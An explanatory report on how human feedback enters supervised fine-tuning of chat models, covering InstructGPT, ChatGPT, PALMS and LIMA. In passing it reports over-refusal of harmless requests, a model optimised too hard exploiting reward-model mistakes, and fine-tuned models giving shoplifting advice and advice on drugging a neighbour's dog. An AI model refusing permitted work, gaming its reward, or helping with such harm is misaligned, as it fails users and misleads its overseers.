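# Human feedback in the supervised fine-tuning of conversational language models

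## What supervised fine-tuning is and where people enter it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training in which a language model learns to imitate chosen responses to given prompts. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from web pages and books. Developers of conversational systems such as ChatGPT use SFT to turn a general predictor of text into a program that answers the person typing. People choose the responses by writing, rating, criticising or correcting them, or by labelling their properties, often as contractors to the developer. Papers call these workers labelers, annotators or crowdworkers; this report calls them all reviewers. Users have their own reasons for using the system, but their reactions may also become training data.

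### Why a base model may answer a question with more questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next token of general text.

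In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) relays an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, may well respond with more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction about web text. Such a request can appear in a list of exercises as easily as above an answer, so a good predictor should assign some probability to both continuations.

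So the failure needn't come from a lack of information about Apollo 11. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed it to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. After fine-tuning, the model still predicts one token at a time, as Aalto University's course text *Instruction Tuning and RLHF* explains, but it favours different continuations. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described fine-tuning as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that the whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That small share makes it unlikely that the model learned much that was new, but it doesn't show which abilities came from which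 stage of training.

### The loss

SFT data consists of pairs: a prompt $x$ and a chosen response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The loss is a number that training tries to make small. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Here $\pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $l$-th token of the chosen response, given the prompt and the response's earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens always come from the chosen response, even where the model would have generated different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for example after example.

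A response might have three tokens, to which the model currently gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the model would write this exact response about one time in a hundred. The loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or 1.6 + 0.7 + 2.3 = 4.6. If later updates raise the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, their product rises to 0.072 and the loss falls to 2.6. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave this response every time.

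The formula has no term for whether the response is true, kind or useful to the person who asked, and it gives no credit for making the same point as $y$ in other words. Somebody made those judgements earlier, when they put $y$ into the data set.

The sum also runs over the response alone. The prompt stays in the input, where it affects every prediction, but its tokens add nothing to the loss. Practitioners call this masking. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes it as a factor that is 1 for target tokens and 0 for the rest. In a conversation of several turns, only the tokens in the assistant's turns get a 1. Masking remains common, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that loss on the prompt wastes training signal on predicting the user's words and may lead the model to memorise prompts.

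It is less clear whether full masking is the best choice. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed including the instruction's tokens in the loss and leaving out only the fixed markers of the chat template. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models to compare the settings. Averaged over five benchmarks, full masking was best in none of their fifteen combinations of model and data set, and full weight on both parts was best in one. The best setting beat full masking by 6.55% on average. But nine of the fifteen gains were below 5%, and some setting was nearly certain to beat full masking because the best of 35 was chosen using the same benchmark scores. More surprisingly, training on the prompts alone, with no responses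 in the loss, often improved instruction following over the base model, so imitating responses can't fully explain why SFT works.

### What one response does to the others

Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the chosen response lowers the total probability of the others. The model gives every candidate token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, explains this calculation in full. For the loss above, the gradient update raises the chosen token's score in proportion to one minus its probability and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

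In the moon landing example, suppose that only three tokens could plausibly come next. "Please", which would start another request, has probability 0.6. "People", the first word of a reviewer's answer, has 0.2, and "The" has the remaining 0.2. One update applied directly to the scores, with a step size of 1, raises "People" to 0.47 and lowers "Please" to 0.35 and "The" to 0.17. That step size is absurdly large, but it makes the change easy to see. "Please", which was the most probable, loses the most. "The" also loses probability, though it might have begun a good answer.

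In a real network the same parameters serve every prompt, so an update on one prompt moves the predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland break this effect into factors. For an update on prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$, the change in what the model predicts on some other prompt $x_o$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x_o) \, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) \, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

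where $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's current prediction and the chosen response, and it shrinks as the model learns. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two inputs are to this particular model, judged by how far the same parameters affect both. $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Their simplest illustration is a classifier of handwritten digits: an update on a picture of a 4 also makes the classifier a little more inclined to call a 9 a 4.

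Ren and Sutherland tested the account on models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After every 25 updates of SFT, they measured the probability of various responses to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the chosen response kept rising. The probabilities of its paraphrases and of a random English sentence rose slightly at first and then fell, although the model had trained on none of them. The probability of scrambled words fell from the start. Responses to *other* training questions also kept becoming more likely, even though they did not answer the question in the prompt. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this causes one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with material from question B. These models are small by current standards and the formula is an approximation for small steps, but the pattern fits the account well.

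SFT depends on this spillover because no team of reviewers can write a response to every request. A demonstration about the moon has to make the model more likely to answer a question about tides rather than extend it. Response types, such as direct answers, clarifying questions, and refusals, spread from demonstrations to other requests, and they can spread too far. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones that resemble them.

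### Six forms of feedback

The loss takes only text as input, so a person can give feedback only by supplying the response, deciding which responses go into the data set, or adding something to the input that comes before the response.

| Form | What the person sees and does | What enters the SFT loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Reads a prompt and writes a response | The person's own text |
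| Rating | Reads a prompt and one or more samples (responses that a model generated) and scores or ranks them | The text of the samples that did well; the score only selects them |
| Attribute label | Reads a sample and marks a property, such as whether it is safe or how helpful it is | The sample, with the label as a condition in the input, or the label itself as text to predict |
| Criticism | Reads a sample and writes what is wrong with it | Usually a revised response; the criticism itself if the model is to learn to write criticism |
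| Edit | Reads a sample and changes it until it will do | The corrected text, part model's wording and part person's |
| User reaction | Reads a response to their own request, then clicks a thumb, complains, rephrases or carries on | Responses that the reaction marks as good, or a correction that the user supplies |

Writing demonstrations is the most demanding task for reviewers. Ouyang and colleagues told their reviewers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, to consider unstated wishes such as truthfulness, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The model then learned to imitate responses based on these guesses.

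Ratings and labels are quicker to give, and developers can use the same judgement for different purposes. The reviewers in that project scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it made things up, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. The project used these judgements to evaluate finished models. For SFT, a developer can keep only the top-rated samples, which moves the model towards whatever raters score highly, or keep all the samples and include their scores in the input. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software library for this kind of training, cites SteerLM as an example of the second method. SteerLM trains a model on responses together with their scores on several dimensions, and the model later produces responses to match the scores it receives as input. Poor responses can stay in the data set because the model learns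 to produce them only when given poor scores.

Demonstrations and edits train the model on a person's wording, and a user's correction may do the same. With a rating, a label or a click, the person can only favor text the model has already produced, so if all the samples are poor, even the best one is a bad training example.

### The boundary with preference training

Ordinary SFT uses only responses that the model should imitate. When a reviewer prefers one sample to another and the developer fine-tunes on the preferred one, the loss does not include the rejected one. The rejected sample's probability may fall because the preferred sample's rises, but the loss does not directly lower it. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, the data set's rejected responses became more probable early in SFT. Preference training, which has several forms, requires both responses and trains the model on the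 contrast between better and worse.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on reviewers' rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. For each pair of responses, the loss falls as the preferred one's score rises relative to the other's.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, because a model optimized too strongly for the score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

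Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on pairs of a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, typically the result of SFT, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to it. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens relative to that reference.

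DPO can widen the gap between the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses while lowering both. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) records that both dropped consistently during DPO, even when the chosen responses were of high quality. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the lost probability moves towards responses outside the training data. Ren and Sutherland found that much of it went to the tokens the model already rated most probable, which need not form a response that anybody preferred. In their measurements, SFT rarely lowered the probability of the chosen response.

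Some developers therefore combine SFT with preference training. The Nemotron team added a small SFT loss on the chosen responses to its preference loss. *ORPO* (2024) combines the SFT loss with a penalty on the rejected response in a single training stage, which makes it preference training by the definition above.

People can do the same work whether their data is used for SFT or DPO. Ren and Sutherland used the same records for both, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one, but left out the less preferred response for SFT. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide to a fine-tuning service that the company is now winding down, specifies correct responses for SFT and pairs of correct and incorrect responses for DPO, so a customer who has collected the pairs can run either. Human comparisons can also contribute to SFT indirectly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning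 for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes how they can train a preference model that then picks the best of many samples for SFT (rejection sampling), so that reviewers' choices between pairs of responses determine which other responses the language model imitates.

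## Written example responses in InstructGPT and ChatGPT

InstructGPT is the family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 in 2021 and 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on demonstrations in a supervised stage, then used a reward model and reinforcement learning. GPT-3 tended to respond to the moon landing request with more requests. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported that InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Because InstructGPT's training went beyond SFT, this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the written examples.

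### Who wrote the demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several samples for the same prompt, and wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts where a good answer needed nuance. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, a question OpenAI included because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement on each. They also looked for an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written responses.

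To be hired, a person had to judge text much as the researchers did. Drawing on psychoanalysis and media theory, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) argued in *Structured Like a Language Model* that the researchers' judgements pass into the model through the selection and instruction of contractors. They noticed that the researchers' description of onboarding contractors, giving them detailed instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room could almost be about training the model. Ouyang and colleagues largely agree, acknowledging that the models follow the researchers' preferences as well as the reviewers'. They also acknowledge that nobody had worked out how different instructions would have changed the result.

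Nineteen of the reviewers answered an anonymous survey. Three quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The data was at least 96% English.

### How the first model drew the prompts for the next

In 2020, OpenAI had few suitable prompts for reviewers to write responses to, because GPT-3 customers seldom typed instructions. They had learned to arrange their text so that a likely continuation would also be useful. A typical prompt might be a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy", with Alfred and Theo filled in and the third line left blank.

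The researchers therefore asked reviewers to write prompts too. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, which the reviewers were asked to keep varied. Others were instructions with several worked examples. The rest were based on the planned uses that companies had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API, which lets customers' programs use the models.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on demonstrations for these prompts and deployed it as a beta in January 2021. Customers could type a plain instruction into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, and get a reasonable response. OpenAI notified them that it might train future models on what they typed. It removed personal information, kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and used the remaining prompts for the next round of demonstrations and rankings.

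So the earlier model helped produce the requests that its successors trained on. This gave OpenAI prompts from people who wanted something done, which reviewers can only approximate when they invent tasks. But people tend to give up on requests that fail, so a weakness in the first model could have kept some kinds of request out of the data for the second. The customers were also disproportionately people in the networks of OpenAI's employees, because for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with those employees.

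Customers wrote only 1,430 of the 12,725 SFT training prompts, and reviewers wrote the other 11,295. In the later stages, customers wrote 80% of the training prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

Even 11,295 is higher than the number of separate ideas, because one instruction could produce several training examples. A reviewer might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" with five labelled tweets. The researchers turned this into five training examples, each with a different tweet to classify and the other four as worked examples in the prompt. Many demonstrations were therefore very short, with a median length of 18 tokens for reviewers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Based on the average lengths, all the demonstrations, including those held back for validation, came to about 620,000 tokens, or roughly the length of five novels.

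The written examples also contained mistakes. One prompt included a news article on unemployment and asked for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend, with rules for capitals and full stops. The reviewer followed the format but wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000 instead of the article's 866,000. Training on that response makes both the correct format and the wrong figure more probable. GPT-3, given the same prompt, continued writing the article.

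### Why the loss got worse while the responses got better

The researchers trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the whole set of demonstrations. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, trained on eight examples per update, so its training took about 25,000 updates. This used 0.13% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining.

Developers hold back some examples from training and compute the model's loss on them to check whether the model is learning something general or only memorising its training examples. They usually stop training when this validation loss starts to rise. InstructGPT's validation loss started to rise after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues kept training because the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the responses both kept improving.

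This looks like a contradiction, but the loss formula allows it. Suppose that a request has two equally good openings, A and B, and that reviewers use each half of the time. After one epoch the model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each, and the remaining 0.2 goes to bad openings. The average loss on held-back demonstrations is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92. After 16 epochs the model gives A 0.89, B 0.10 and the bad openings 0.01. The average loss is now

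$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln 0.89 + \ln 0.10\right) \approx 1.21$$

which is clearly worse. But the model now opens badly one time in a hundred, where before it was one in five. The loss charges heavily for the low probability of B, although a user who gets A has no reason to complain. A reader sees one response and judges whether it is good. The validation loss measures how well the model predicted which of many acceptable responses a particular reviewer happened to write.

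Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though some of their other measurements fit it. They gave the models pairs of sentences from the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, which differ in the social group they mention, and computed how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. Scores range from 0 for complete certainty to 1 bit for an even split. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.41 and the SFT model 0.24, so the long fine-tuning had made the model more certain on a task unrelated to following instructions. A more certain model gives less varied responses. In the example above, opening B has nearly disappeared, and a user who wanted several different story ideas would notice.

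Validation loss is still useful, because it would also rise if the model were memorizing its demonstrations and getting worse at everything else. But the researchers needed people's judgements to distinguish that case from one where the model was improving. They chose the final SFT models by the reward model's score, which they had found to predict human preference better than validation loss did. Because the reward model was trained on reviewers' rankings, even the "supervised" model depended on comparisons as well as demonstrations.

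### What a million public examples lacked

Language models can also learn to follow instructions from existing public datasets. FLAN and T0 are collections of such datasets for tasks such as classification, translation and summarisation, with a natural-language instruction added to each task. Both are far larger than a dataset 40 contractors could write. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each collection, in separate runs, and used the reward model to pick the best version from each run. Both selected versions had been trained on 896,000 examples, about seventy times the number of demonstrations.

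Reviewers then compared the two models' responses with the SFT model's on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the FLAN model's response 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues call these models "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which seems to understate the difference. The public data still helped, since both models scored higher than plain GPT-3 on reviewers' 1-to-7 quality scale and roughly matched GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

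Ouyang and colleagues explain the gap mainly by what customers wanted. Reviewers sorted the prompts in the reward model's data by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text, such as stories or adverts | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
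| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Generation and brainstorming account for about 57% of the prompts, and classification and both kinds of question answering for about 18%. Public datasets have nearly the opposite emphasis, because researchers built them to be easy to score. A program can check whether a model labelled a film review "positive", but it can't easily check whether a short story about a bear at the beach is any good. A model trained on a million examples from these datasets gets a lot of practice at giving brief, checkable answers, but little at the open-ended writing that most customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues add that it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of real requests.

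The comparison shows that a small dataset chosen to resemble real use can work better than a far larger one chosen for other reasons. This is not enough to conclude that human-written demonstrations beat public datasets in general, because the test prompts came from the same service as some of the training prompts, and the judges came from the same pool as the people who wrote the demonstrations. A test made of classification tasks might well have favoured FLAN.

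### What reinforcement learning added

In the project's best-known result, reviewers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points, when both models had 175 billion parameters. This figure reflects the full pipeline of demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning. It also depends on how people prompt GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and when the best one was added to GPT-3's prompts, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%.

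Reviewers preferred the models with reinforcement learning, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the introductory text, and plain GPT-3. Demonstrations therefore helped more than prompting did, but InstructGPT still beat the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the later stages also used rankings for another 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning also started from a separate model, trained for only two epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in, rather than from the 16-epoch model.

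Ouyang and colleagues' automatic tests of the largest models give a more detailed picture:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: answers that are true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: answers that are true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| DROP, no worked examples in the prompt (F1 score) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with worked examples (F1 score) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |
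| Toxicity of text when told to be biased and offensive (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but barely changed the share that were both true and informative, so most of the true answers it added were uninformative. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased the share that were both, but the size of that gain is doubtful. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring overstated it, and human judges found a small but significant improvement over GPT-3.

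DROP tests reasoning about a passage, and its F1 score measures the word overlap between an answer and a short reference answer. SFT alone lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8, but with worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3. The model probably still had the ability, but it may have stopped giving answers in the form needed to score well unless the prompt included examples.

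The SFT model was the least toxic model in human ratings too, but reviewers liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken ones, which would not be surprising, since most of the demonstrations were short.

### Disagreement, guesses and putting helpfulness first

Reviewers who produced the training data agreed with one another on which response was better 72.6% of the time. A second group, who wrote none of the data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening reviewers for agreement with the researchers doesn't appear to have made them agree more with each other. Ouyang and colleagues call both rates quite high, and both are similar to the 73% that OpenAI's researchers had reached among themselves in earlier work on summaries. But two people choosing at random would agree half of the time.

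These rates describe comparisons, and nobody reported how similar two reviewers' demonstrations for the same prompt would have been. The SFT data contains only one demonstration per prompt, so it doesn't show where reviewers would have disagreed, and the model learns one person's answer as though it were the only right one.

The person writing an example response had to guess what the customer meant. One of OpenAI's sample customer prompts, which were invented but modelled on real ones, consists only of "start with where". Reviewers marked about 5% of the SFT training prompts as ambiguous. They never saw the setting in which a customer would use the response.

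The people who judged the responses also had to infer what the customer wanted from the prompt alone. If they misread a request in the same way as the person who wrote the demonstration, the model scores well even though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers' inferences could differ from users' intentions. The 85% figure measures the preferences of hired readers, and customers' own satisfaction could be higher or lower.

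Reviewers were instructed to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For most tasks in the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They explained that the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about, but that training a model to refuse required difficult decisions about when it should. Different customers' products carry different risks, and a model that learned to refuse might also refuse harmless requests.

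In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3, the base model, continues with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gives advice on shoplifting. They attribute this to the priority on helpfulness. It also follows from their method, because a model trained to imitate reviewers and earn their approval will answer if the reviewers treat answering as the best response. GPT-3's output was arguably safer here, but only because the model misinterpreted the question.

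It is uncertain how much of this came from the demonstrations. Only 0.9% of the SFT training prompts had sensitive content, compared with 6.9% for the reward model, so there were few written examples of either complying with or refusing such requests. In the toxicity test above, the full pipeline, not SFT alone, made the model more willing to write offensive text on request.

The training prompts had other gaps. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set held too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them. Yet the model often followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in the data. With unfamiliar material, it was better at doing what a prompt asked than at getting the details right. When asked in Swedish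 for a story about a frog, for example, it wrote one mostly in English.

### ChatGPT's trainers wrote both sides

InstructGPT's demonstrations were mostly single responses to single prompts. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The trainers could consult model-written suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form, mixed it with the new conversations, and fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3.5 series on the result. It then collected rankings and applied reinforcement learning, as it had for InstructGPT.

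A trainer who plays both user and assistant knows what each request means. The trainer can also demonstrate things that take more than one exchange, such as answering a follow-up question or admitting an earlier mistake. But a trainer who knows what the user means has little reason to ask. OpenAI listed among ChatGPT's faults that it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant, when ideally it would ask a clarifying question. OpenAI didn't say why, but the model may have had few examples of asking, both because trainers had no need to ask and because InstructGPT's reviewers skipped the most unclear prompts.

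A trainer who accepts a model's suggested sentence is selecting text rather than writing it, so the demonstration reflects the earlier model's habits as well as the trainer's judgement. OpenAI didn't disclose how often trainers used the suggestions or how heavily they edited them.

OpenAI also described a problem that better writing can't fix. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. Suppose a trainer correctly names the architect of a little-known town hall. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to share what it knows. If not, the demonstration teaches it to name someone confidently without knowing the answer, and it may invent an architect when asked about another town hall. If the trainer instead writes "I don't know" and the model does know, it learns to withhold the answer. The trainer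 can't tell whether the model knows the fact, and the loss is computed the same way in either case.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's wordiness had a different origin. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and training optimized too heavily for a high reward score. Trainers can pass on this preference by ranking longer answers higher, even if nobody writes a long demonstration.

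OpenAI has since turned to specialists for some of this work. It announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The experts belonged to a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Stephen in Irish Tech News, each expert did one or more of several tasks, including "Writing ideal responses for mental health-related prompts" and analysing the model's own responses.

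A clinician is better placed than a general contractor to know how to reply well to a suicidal person, so using clinicians addresses one weakness of the 2022 method. In the announcement, OpenAI credits the whole effort with a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI measured this itself, against its own standard, and gave one figure for all the experts' work, with no separate figure for the responses they wrote. The task description does not establish that those responses became SFT data, since ideal responses can also be used as references for grading a model's answers.

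## Small datasets revised after the model fails, in PALMS and LIMA

InstructGPT's supervised stage used nearly 13,000 prompts. Two other projects noticeably changed a model's responses with far fewer examples. In both, the researchers looked at where the fine-tuned model did badly and added examples covering those weaknesses. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used 80 questions and answers to change how GPT-3 handled sensitive subjects. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used 1,000 examples to turn a base model into a general assistant, and later added 30 more.

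### Eighty answers for GPT-3

Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, first chose eight categories of sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On health, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. They took most of the positions from US and international human rights law, and offered them as examples that other groups could replace with their own.

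They then wrote the questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. After a first round of fine-tuning and testing, they added ten more on categories where the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" For these ten, the writer worked from an outline of the desired position.

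The outlines left room for judgement. One question was "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The outline for it said only to refer the person to a medical professional and not to encourage alternative treatments. The writer ignored the scar, wrote about the person's safety and gave the number of a domestic violence hotline. So the model learned from one writer's view of what this person needed, and that view was arguably better than the outline's instruction.

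In an earlier, failed attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the fine-tuned model's responses were no better than her examples and tended to be more biased. The guidelines for the professional writing called for an encyclopaedic style without first person, anecdotes or contractions, with a simplified answer in the first sentence and a summary in the last. In trial runs on the largest GPT-3 model, punctuation, response length and success in answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. Punctuation and length concern form, so 60 examples may be enough to teach a style but not a position on terrorism. The final dataset came to about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

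For the final test, Solaiman and Dennison wrote five questions in each category and generated three responses to each, for a total of 120 responses per model. Three people rated every response from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position, without knowing which model had produced it. Because fine-tuning on any well-edited text might have helped, the test included control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from sources such as books and Wikipedia.

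They did this at eight model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models fine-tuned on the 80 answers had higher average ratings than the base and control models, and their ratings rose with size. On an automatic toxicity score, the largest base model did worst and its fine-tuned version did best, with the control model in between. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that larger models would need fewer examples for the same change. They only varied the number of examples on the largest model, so they didn't test this. At 175 billion parameters, the average ratings were:

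| Category | Base model | Fine-tuned on the 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The gains average about one point but vary by category. Solaiman and Dennison published five of the ten targeted questions. Two of them, on what makes a person beautiful or likeable, fall in the category that gained most, and none concerns terrorism, which gained least. This is consistent with the targeted answers producing much of the gain, but doesn't prove it, because nobody published ratings for a model trained on the first 70 answers alone.

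When asked how to treat cancer, the base model gave dietary advice and disparaged oncologists' training, while the fine-tuned model recommended seeing a doctor, with treatment depending on the diagnosis. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the fine-tuned model began its response with "It depends on who you ask", much as the writer had answered the question about beauty. But 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training data, so the model gave this type of response to questions well beyond its examples. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was drawing on text in its pretraining data that already expressed such views.

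GPT-3 lost little of its general ability in the fine-tuning. On 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, word puzzles and similar skills, the fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the base model. The largest loss was about two points, on six-digit addition.

The ratings measure agreement with positions that two researchers chose, which isn't necessarily the same as helping the person who asked. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, and argues that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators all need to be considered. The evaluators were 74% white. Solaiman and Dennison also warn that the method may work less well for cultures with little text in the pretraining data, if it depends on views already present there.

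### A thousand examples for a general assistant

Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, started from a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters. They took 400 of their examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing dataset of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

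Most of the people who wrote LIMA's demonstrations did not know they were doing so. Human feedback entered through readers' votes and the researchers' selection. Zhou and colleagues kept only the top Stack Exchange answer to a highly rated question, and only if it had a score of at least 10. They threw out answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They also replaced the usual opening of wikiHow articles, "This article", with "The following answer". This made the answers more alike in style while keeping the questions varied.

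They then showed crowd workers pairs of responses to 300 prompts, one from LIMA and one from another system, and asked which was better or whether neither was. The workers judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58%, and in 65% that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 machine-written examples.

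These percentages include ties, so readers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. As with InstructGPT, the test resembled the training data. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the groups had given them shared assumptions.

When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses on their own merits, half were excellent and six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. LIMA did less well on safety. Its training set included 13 examples that showed a partial or full refusal, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one unsafe response, it advised a user on which medicine to use to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

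To find out which qualities of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to sixteenfold made no clear difference. Meta's Llama 2 team later also chose fewer, better examples.

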